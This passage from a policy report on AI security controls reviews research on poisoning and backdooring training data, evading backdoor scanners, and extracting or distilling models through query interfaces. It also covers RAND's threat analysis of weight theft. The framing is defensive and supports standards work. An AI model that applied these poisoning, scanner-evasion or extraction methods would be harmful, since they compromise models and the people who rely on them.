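ASD has avoided much of this dispute by adding new controls to its general catalogue where no existing one fits, so its assessors use one document. This seems the best model for the NZISM. The GCSB could start with query limits, safe file formats and checks on the source of models and training data, all of which an assessor can examine without being an AI specialist. ASD's short controls would need more explanation than they have in Australia, particularly on poisoning, and ISO/IEC 27090 could supply some of it.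 EN 304 223 would still be useful for models that agencies buy, because the NZISM can't govern how overseas developers train them.

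## Experiments on data poisoning and the controls against it

Under the Australian ISM, developers should verify the source and integrity of training data, validate it, and monitor the model's performance. Researchers have tested versions of these measures against poisoning, and each works against some forms but has almost no effect on others.

### What a hash proves

A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, but the file could already have been harmful then. The check relies on the fact that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, and the developer has to get the publisher's hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

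*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get bad data into large public datasets without breaking into anything. In one, called split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that are on a dataset's list of web addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections.

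Poisoning a small share of a dataset can be enough to change a model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on it, they changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They checked two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

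The second route, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators usually reverse vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot process would reach them. They estimated that an attacker unhindered by bans or limits on editing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way.

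Hashing blocks the first route, provided the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domains. It doesn't block the second, because the publisher would be hashing a snapshot that already contained the bad edit. Delaying the snapshot's release works better against the second route. On English Wikipedia, about half of reversions happen within five minutes of the edit and 90% within a day, so holding each snapshot for a day before release would remove most of the vandalism.

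Even when used against split-view poisoning, hash checks can reject many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A developer who enforced the check strictly would discard 62% of the images still available, and so has a good reason to turn it off. A more tolerant "perceptual" hash accepts resized images, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

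Many people also skipped the hash check when one was available. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, and the researchers added a verification option to the most widely used download tool.

A provenance record can expose an impostor or an unapproved source, but it can't expose the housing agency's 200 false cases, because they came from a genuine partner. The record is more useful after someone discovers the fraud, when the agency can use it to find and remove every case the employee filed, then retrain the model. Without it, the agency might have to discard all 200,000 records.

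### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more of it.

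The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every setup three times, which made 72 models in all.

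The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured gibberish by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. A rise of 50 is noticeable, and the rise in the poisoned models was more than 200 by the end of training. Their output was normal without the trigger.

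In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

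These results may not hold for today's leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or get round its safety training. It also argues that the difficulty of getting documents into a training set has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need.

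The backdoors may not last, either. In the study's tests, those planted in pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But those tests used fairly small models and a simple form of later training. Souly and colleagues also cite other work in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models. So 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, but nobody has shown that they can compromise a finished commercial assistant.

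### What a spot check would miss

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

Suppose the developer validates the data by reading documents chosen at random. If a share *s* of the documents is poisoned and someone reads *k* of them, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

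1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The table assumes that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones on average.

| Training data | Poisoned documents | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 | Reading needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 1 in 28,600 | 3.4% | 30% | 86,000 documents |
| 260 billion tokens | 1 in 619,000 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 1.85 million documents |

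A person reading one document a minute would need more than 15 working years to read 1.85 million documents. A developer who read 10,000 documents and found nothing wrong could honestly report having validated the data, but would have had a 98% chance of missing this attack.

A reader is much more likely to see a false case when the dataset is small. At the housing agency, reading 3,000 records instead of 500 raises the chance from 39% to 95%, although the reader still has to recognise that the case is false.

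### Automatic filters

Developers of large models use software to filter all their training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned data would get through these filters if an attacker posted it in public comments on websites. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages rather than on live sites.

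About 3.4% of the pages had comments, and 71.9% of the simulated posts survived text extraction. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the surviving posts. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall survival rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

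The filters removed almost 95% of the poisoned pages that reached them and about 93% of pages with ordinary comments, and the difference wasn't significant. They were discarding poor pages, whether or not those pages contained poison.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for real material from Poison Fountain, a campaign that supplies defective text for AI crawlers to collect. The filters used to build FineWeb, a large public training set, kept 27 of 158 documents. Of those 27, 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering, although with so few documents the increase could be due to chance. A rule that removed much of the campaign's text also removed genuine technical documentation, because both had an unusual format.

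Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the cruder kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. False claims tend to survive because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the text.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, went further and gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. They used a model that favoured a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, to write short answers to ordinary questions, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining answers, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit, looked like training data for a concise assistant. Models trained on this data, including models from other developers, still came to favour the subject. Qwen3-14B named Reagan as a favourite 96% of the time after training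 on the pro-Reagan data, compared with never after clean training. The effect varied a lot, and the figure for Gemma-4-12B was only 6%.

None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model reviewed the answers after being told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, but it correctly sorted the data into five categories only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The GCSB's suggested validation, which checks length and format, would not catch data like this.

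The main tests used datasets in which every answer was poisoned, so the results apply better to an organisation that buys a whole dataset from one supplier than to one that collects text from thousands of websites. In this study, the percentage of poisoned answers mattered more than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers, and both were 40% poisoned.

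### Testing a dataset on its own

Before accepting a supplier's data, a careful buyer might train a small test model on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test can give false assurance, because poison that seems harmless alone can become effective when mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model, initially identical to the first, was trained on these lists and never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training didn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

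Their explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. It mostly attributes the German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, and that leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

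*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*m* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *m* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 (the clean data are unrelated to the poison) to 1 (they are the same kind of data). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. If *a* is 50, *c* is 1,500 and there are 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% isn't separate evidence for the explanation.

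The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which Clarke and colleagues trained to misread digits that had a white patch in one corner. The patch caused the error on kinds of digit they had never poisoned 9.8% of the time without the extra clean images and 60.5% with them.

The evidence so far comes from small models and poison made by the researchers, who haven't tested the effect in pretraining. It still applies directly to organisations that combine data from several sources. If each of the housing agency's partners puts its name on its records, one partner's name could in principle act as the trigger, and the other 29 partners' records would supply the clean contrast. The agency would therefore need to test the model trained on the combined data, using prompts that mention each partner.

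Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this. An agency that did so should keep its provenance records separate from the text the model reads.

These experiments also make it hard to set a limit on poisoned data in a standard. Adding clean data made little difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoors, weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer* and strengthened the one in *Homeopathic Learning*. A rule requiring that less than 0.1% of a dataset come from unverified sources would therefore have no general justification.

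### Monitoring performance

If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, a backdoor that works every time lowers average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned model on eight standard benchmarks, and each score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Benchmarks can also miss harm from poisoning that needs no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, tested the effect of planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a widely used training set. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The researchers had generated 150,000 such articles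 in a day.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice the poisoning, even though some of its patients were getting worse advice about vaccines.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things like drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, and about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. This is a good result, and because the check examines answers, it can catch errors from both attackers and ordinary bad data. But it needs a reliable database of correct answers, and there is no such database for how long a family can safely wait for housing.

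If the housing agency monitored only overall accuracy, it would miss the attack on one landlord's tenants. Comparing ratings by landlord might reveal it, especially if staff later checked what happened to the families.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

If the data checks fail, a developer can still examine the trained model. This is also the only option for an organisation that downloads a model without its training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, audits of the trained models sometimes found the attack when filtering the data had not, but did worse when the attack had a trigger.

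One of the best results comes from Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which prompts a language model to output poisoned examples it has memorised, then searches them for likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

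The scanner relies on the model revealing something related to its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. But comparing the suspect model with a second one did make that text stand out, so having a second model may help.

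For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) reports catching 96.55% of backdoored add-ons (small files that adapt a model to a style or subject), with false alarms on 10.95% of clean ones. The scanner's usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. If 10 of the 10,000 add-ons on a website had backdoors, the scanner would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,090 clean files, so more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong. It would be a reasonable first step before closer inspection, but a poor basis for blocking files automatically.

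An attacker who knows the detection method can also defeat it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method failed on all 16 backdoors from an attacker who had adapted to it, and those backdoors worked as well as before.

Research on removing backdoors has made some progress. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, and found that switching some features off suppressed the backdoor. The researchers already knew the triggers, which a victim wouldn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that, in the models tested, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but concludes that no current result is a general certificate that a model is clean.

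More training on clean data can also weaken poison. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues found that after instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers), a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias they had planted, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But given the results in *Homeopathic Learning*, a developer can't assume that adding clean data is always safe. The dependable remedy is to remove the bad records and retrain from a clean starting point, which requires knowing which records are bad.

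### Which poisoning each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Check a hash | Changes made after hashing, including split-view poisoning | Anything already in the data, including frontrunning edits |
| Verify and record the source | Data from impostors and unapproved sources | Poison from a genuine source, though the record helps with removal |
| Delay and review public edits | Most obvious vandalism | Subtle changes that moderators accept |
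| Read a sample | Obvious poison in small datasets | A few hundred documents in a very large dataset; plausible false records |
| Filter all the data | Malformed text and some crude poison | Fluent false claims; poison with no visible content |
| Monitor average performance | Poison that damages the whole model | Backdoors and most targeted poisoning |
| Scan the trained model | Some backdoors, mainly those with a fixed trigger and output | Unusual triggers; attackers who adapt to the scanner |

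The Australian controls on training data address poisoning directly, but a developer could apply all of them properly and still train a model with a backdoor. They are most effective for an organisation with a small dataset and few suppliers. The housing agency knows all 30 of its partners, can read 3,000 records, and can compare its model's ratings with what later happened to the families. The developer of the language model that the agency downloaded probably had none of these advantages, and the agency cannot detect poisoning in that developer's training data by checking its own records.

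## Experiments and threat analyses on model theft

The owner of a stolen model still has a working copy, so they may never notice the theft. General standards cover weight theft well and extraction only partly. Researchers have measured how many queries an attacker needs to extract a model and which defences make extraction harder. A break-in by an intelligence service is hard to reproduce in a realistic experiment, so the best evidence on weight theft is a threat analysis, in which experts list the possible attack routes and estimate who could use them.

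### What counts as a copy

An attacker who extracts a model trains a copy *g* on the answers of the original *f*. One measure of success is how often the two agree:

agreement = share of test inputs *x* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

How closely a copied model matches the original depends on the inputs used to test it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested their copies on realistic inputs and on random ones. One copied neural network agreed with the original on 98.2% of the realistic inputs and 94.3% of the random ones. A rival insurer would care mostly about realistic houses, while someone looking for inputs that fool the model might need the copy to match it on unusual ones too.

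Task accuracy measures how often the copy gives the correct answer. A copy can be accurate yet disagree with the original model wherever the original is wrong. The strictest test is whether the attacker has recovered the original model's parameters.

### Small models, with and without confidence scores

Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data, some of them in their own accounts on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, and attacked them through the normal query interfaces. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of *d* features by a weight, adds a constant *β*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. If the service returns the exact probability, the attacker can reverse the last step:

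*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *β* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Each answer gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries reveal the whole model. For the two-class models tested, this took 41 queries on average and at most 113.

Larger models needed more queries. A model on Amazon that read handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents to copy, and the copy agreed with it on every tested input. Small neural networks took an average of 5,410 queries to copy with more than 99.9% agreement. Decision trees need a different method. The attacker changes one feature at a time and uses the confidence score to recognise which branch gave the answer. A credit-risk tree on BigML took 1,150 queries to copy.

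The obvious defence is to return only the label, such as "7" or "high urgency". This increased the number of queries needed by a factor of up to about 100 but didn't prevent extraction. With 65,000 queries, the researchers could still copy the digit model with more than 99.9% agreement. For neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement.

Rounding the scores helped much less. For models similar to the digit reader, four or five decimal places were as useful to the attacker as full precision. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it was still far more effective than an attack using labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees better. An assessor checking compliance with the Australian control on exact confidence scores should therefore be wary if an agency returns 0.87 instead of 0.8731.

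That control does little to protect the home insurer, because the insurer's quoted price is itself a precise number. In the 2016 tests, rounding the confidence scores of trees that predict a number had no effect, because the prediction alone identified the branch. The insurer could round its prices, but it would then charge some customers more or less than it meant to.

Extraction can also expose people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model, then worked privately on the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people the original was trained on. They estimated that reconstructing the faces directly from the original would take about 800,000 queries. The housing agency's language model is far larger and works differently, so these figures don't apply to it, but the agency should still treat extraction as a privacy risk.

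### How long a query limit delays a thief

If an attacker needs *B* queries and has *a* accounts, each limited to *L* queries a day, extraction takes *B* / (*aL*) days. The table applies an assumed limit of 200 queries a day per account, the same limit used earlier for the housing agency, to the query counts from 2016 and rounds up to whole days.

| Model and type of answer | Queries needed | One account | 30 accounts |
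|---|---|---|---|
| Digit model, exact scores | 650 | 4 days | 1 day |
| Digit model, labels only | 65,000 | 325 days | 11 days |
| Small neural network, exact scores | 5,410 | 28 days | 1 day |
| Small neural network, labels only | 108,200 | 541 days | 19 days |

Limiting daily use and hiding exact scores work much better together than separately. Under a limit of 200 cases a day, an attack from a single account takes only four days if exact scores are visible, but most of a year if they are hidden. With 30 accounts, the attack takes 11 days even with the scores hidden. Cutting the limit to 50 a day would extend that to 44 days, but the housing agency's partners normally send about 50 cases a day and would exceed the limit in a busy week.

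Well-funded copiers can get far more than 30 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Even with a limit of 10 exchanges a day per account, the campaigns could have collected the same total in 67 days.

A query limit is therefore only as effective as the owner's control over who gets an account. The housing agency knows its 30 partners and can limit each organisation's queries as well as total use. The insurer's public quotation page, however, accepts anyone. An assessor checking a rate limit should ask how hard it would be for one person to open a second account or hundreds more.

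### Recovering part of a commercial language model

Large language models have too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them this way. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of some commercial models.

To choose its next token, a language model computes a list of *h* numbers from the prompt, then multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

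scores = *W* · *g*(prompt)

Here *g* stands for all the earlier layers. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but an *h* of only a few thousand, so every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same few thousand patterns. An attacker who collects the scores for more than *h* prompts can count these patterns to find *h*, the model's width. The attacker can then recover *W*, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

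No provider the researchers knew of returned all the scores, but OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this until they had a score for every token.

Extracting the layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Finding the width cost about $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 and $800 for another, and the researchers estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, respectively. OpenAI gave permission for the attacks and confirmed that the widths were correct.

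OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had found that the attack cost about a tenth as much when a user could set a bias and see probabilities in the same request. A provider can therefore raise the cost by forbidding that combination while keeping both features. They were less enthusiastic about rate limits, because to catch someone with many accounts, the provider would have to pool queries from all its users, which raises privacy problems.

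The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences from the theft of this one. For standards, the finding shows a risk in interface details that few assessors would examine. The Australian control on confidence scores could reasonably cover token probabilities, but its wording would not lead an assessor to ask about the bias setting.

### Distilling a language model

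An attacker can copy a language model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its parameters. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences, describes distillation as arguably the more practical threat, because the attacker can use standard fine-tuning tools and doesn't need to know how the original is built. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted protected reasoning through their conversations with the models, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

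Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six distillation methods under the same conditions. Each method used the answers to 1,000 queries to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to train one with 8 billion. The simplest method, training directly on the answers, produced a model that averaged 61.1% accuracy across six tests, and no other method did noticeably better.

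A method that kept only the final answers produced an equally accurate copy, but its writing bore little resemblance to the original's. The copy scored 0.07 for textual similarity, compared with 0.34 for the straightforward method. Which copy is better depends on whether the thief wants correct answers or a convincing imitation.

More queries didn't reliably produce a better copy. Liu and colleagues tried four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the number of queries grew, accuracy held steady or rose slightly for two methods and fell for the other two. One likely reason is that the smaller model was already a capable assistant and had little general knowledge left to gain. A specialised skill, such as rating housing cases the way one agency does, may depend more on the number of examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a limit of 1,000 queries protects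 a language model better than a limit of 10,000.

### Monitoring, altered answers and watermarks

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, and most of them worked against some methods of copying but not others.

Two query-monitoring detectors recognised the traffic from a method that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but traffic that used questions from existing datasets was hard to tell apart from ordinary use. If the charity's employee sent the housing agency's model old but genuine cases, this kind of detector would probably miss them, and the agency would have to rely on noticing the unusual volume of queries.

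In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommend examining accounts as well as queries. They suggest comparing each account's use with its subscription and looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also ask AI companies and cloud platforms to share what they find, because copiers spread their queries across several providers so that no single provider sees the pattern.

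The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences. One made copies worse under one copying method but had little effect under two others, and the most consistent defence did only modest damage to the copies. *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out that stronger alterations also make the service worse for honest users. The housing agency could hardly use this defence, because if it wrongly suspected a partner and altered the ratings, a family could wait longer for a home.

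A provider that shows token scores can alter the scores instead of the text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a transformation that removes information useful for distillation from the scores, which would not help a service that returns only text. The paper reports that the transformation made copies much worse while preserving the original model's accuracy.

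An owner can watermark a model by putting a statistical pattern into its answers, then look for traces of that pattern in a suspected copy. Watermarking can't prevent copying. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarking schemes. One usually left no detectable signal in the copy, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal for copies trained on watermarked answers than for copies trained on clean ones. A separate test that used diagnostic questions to identify copies didn't reliably rank them above unrelated models. An owner who relied on these methods in court could miss a real copy or accuse the wrong company.

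Removing a watermark makes the thief's copy worse. With one scheme, paraphrasing the answers before training the copy on them weakened the watermark's signal but lowered the copy's similarity to the original from 0.38 to 0.17. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the signal further and reduced the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

Tests like these may still make defences look better than they are, because researchers usually measure the copy as soon as distillation ends. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real attacker would keep training the copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. After this further training, some defences that had seemed effective failed. The researchers also used data that is easy to get from current interfaces to improve a copy's reasoning. It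 improved as much as it did with more sophisticated attacks that extract the original model's full hidden reasoning.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which reports early evidence that new methods for defending the company's own service cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the fall to limits on access to the model's reasoning. The figures don't show how much worse the copiers' models became as a result. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if copiers can still reconstruct the model's approximate reasoning. Still, the fall in harvested data suggests that a provider can make large-scale copying much harder if its staff keep changing the defences, though an agency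 that sets a query limit once and leaves it until its next accreditation shouldn't expect a similar result.

### Ways to steal the weights

The most detailed threat analysis of weight theft is by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a leading AI model. Most of these methods have already been used against other kinds of system.

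Only five of the 38 attacks are specific to AI, and two of those are extraction and distillation. The other 33 would work against any valuable file, and include exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, compromising a supplier, bribing an employee and breaking into the building. This supports treating weight theft mainly as a conventional security problem. The range of attacks also shows why one strong control isn't enough, since good encryption does little against an employee who is allowed to decrypt the file.

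Forgotten copies are one of the most relevant items on the list for an organisation that fine-tunes models. Training often leaves behind intermediate versions of a model, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. RAND gives the example of Uber, which lost user data through backups in a less secure, non-production environment. The housing agency could lose its weights in the same way if it fine-tunes in its development environment.

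The experts also rated how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts agreed less about the most capable attackers, and RAND warns that its ratings may be too low because many state operations never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker and listed the measures it would expect at that level. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

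| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and people who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, query limits for each set of credentials |
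| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND doesn't present the levels as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. According to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force is now trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

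There is little public evidence of which security levels AI developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's impression, and the speaker said that the companies don't state their levels publicly. If it is right, a determined insider could have stolen many of the world's most valuable models.

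### Where a general baseline fits

An agency that applies the NZISM's baseline controls well, including the recommended ones, would probably reach SL1 and much of SL2. The manual's measures on logins, access, logging, patching and encryption match most of what RAND lists at SL1. SL2 includes more measures for the weights themselves, such as tracking every copy on the network. It also makes external reviews mandatory, while the NZISM only recommends independent review.

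RAND's list for SL3 is the clearest evidence that a general baseline doesn't go further. Full implementation of NIST's SP 800-171, a general standard for protecting sensitive US government information held by contractors, is only one of about 40 items on the list. The others include an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, and two independent layers of security.

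An agency that meets only the Minimum Cyber Security Standards at the required maturity is probably nearer SL1, and only for the systems those standards cover. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not enough to place an organisation on the scale, because the organisation chooses its own scope and many of its own controls.

These placements come from comparing lists of measures, so inspecting a particular agency could change them considerably. A secure cloud platform might raise the agency's level, since RAND notes that organisations gain many protections just by using one. But a single unprotected copy of the weights could let an amateur steal the model, however good the agency's other controls are.

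### What is there to steal in New Zealand?

RAND wrote its levels for frontier AI models. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the weights of such a model avoids nearly all of that expense. Most New Zealand organisations have no comparable model. RAND also sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, such as the one the housing agency downloaded.

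The agency's fine-tuned version is different, but its commercial value is probably small. Anyone with the 200,000 case records could download the same base model and fine-tune it cheaply. The records are the scarce part, so a thief who can reach them has little reason to steal the model. The model becomes the better target if the agency protects it less carefully than the records, for instance by sending the weights to a contractor.

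A stolen model can also be worth more to a thief than it cost to build. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone with a copy of a fraud or spam detector can use it to work out how to avoid detection. A tax agency's fraud model might be cheap to train but very useful to people planning fraud.

Small models are also easier to steal. RAND expects the weights of leading models to take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary USB stick.

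An organisation that only uses a model through an API does not hold the model's weights, so a thief would target its documents, its instructions to the model, or the key that lets its software send queries. Ordinary controls on data and credentials apply to all of these. The supplier has to protect the model itself, and the customer can influence that protection mostly through its choice of supplier and the terms of the contract.

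Organisations that train their own models on data nobody else has, as the home insurer does, have the most to lose. A competitor, or an analyst about to join one, might want the insurer's pricing model, though a foreign intelligence service probably would not. RAND includes industrial spies and disgruntled employees among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, but does not consider insider threats at SL2. A general baseline could therefore leave the insurer exposed to the people most likely to steal its model.

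The insurer could improve on this without meeting all of SL3. It could let fewer people read the weights file, and have everyone else use the model through software that returns prices but can't export the parameters. Both measures are ordinary access control, so the NZISM and ISO/IEC 27001 already provide a basis for them once the insurer recognises that the file is worth stealing.

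## Experiments on adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights or training data may still be able to send it an input. From June 2024 to September 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended measuring the perplexity of users' prompts as a control against malicious inputs. Few standards specify a technique so precisely, and researchers have tested this one repeatedly, so it is a good case for judging whether a prescribed control works.

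### Perplexity filters

The formula given earlier for perplexity, or how improbable a text looks to a language model, is equivalent to a geometric mean of inverse probabilities:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*_N)^(1/*N*)

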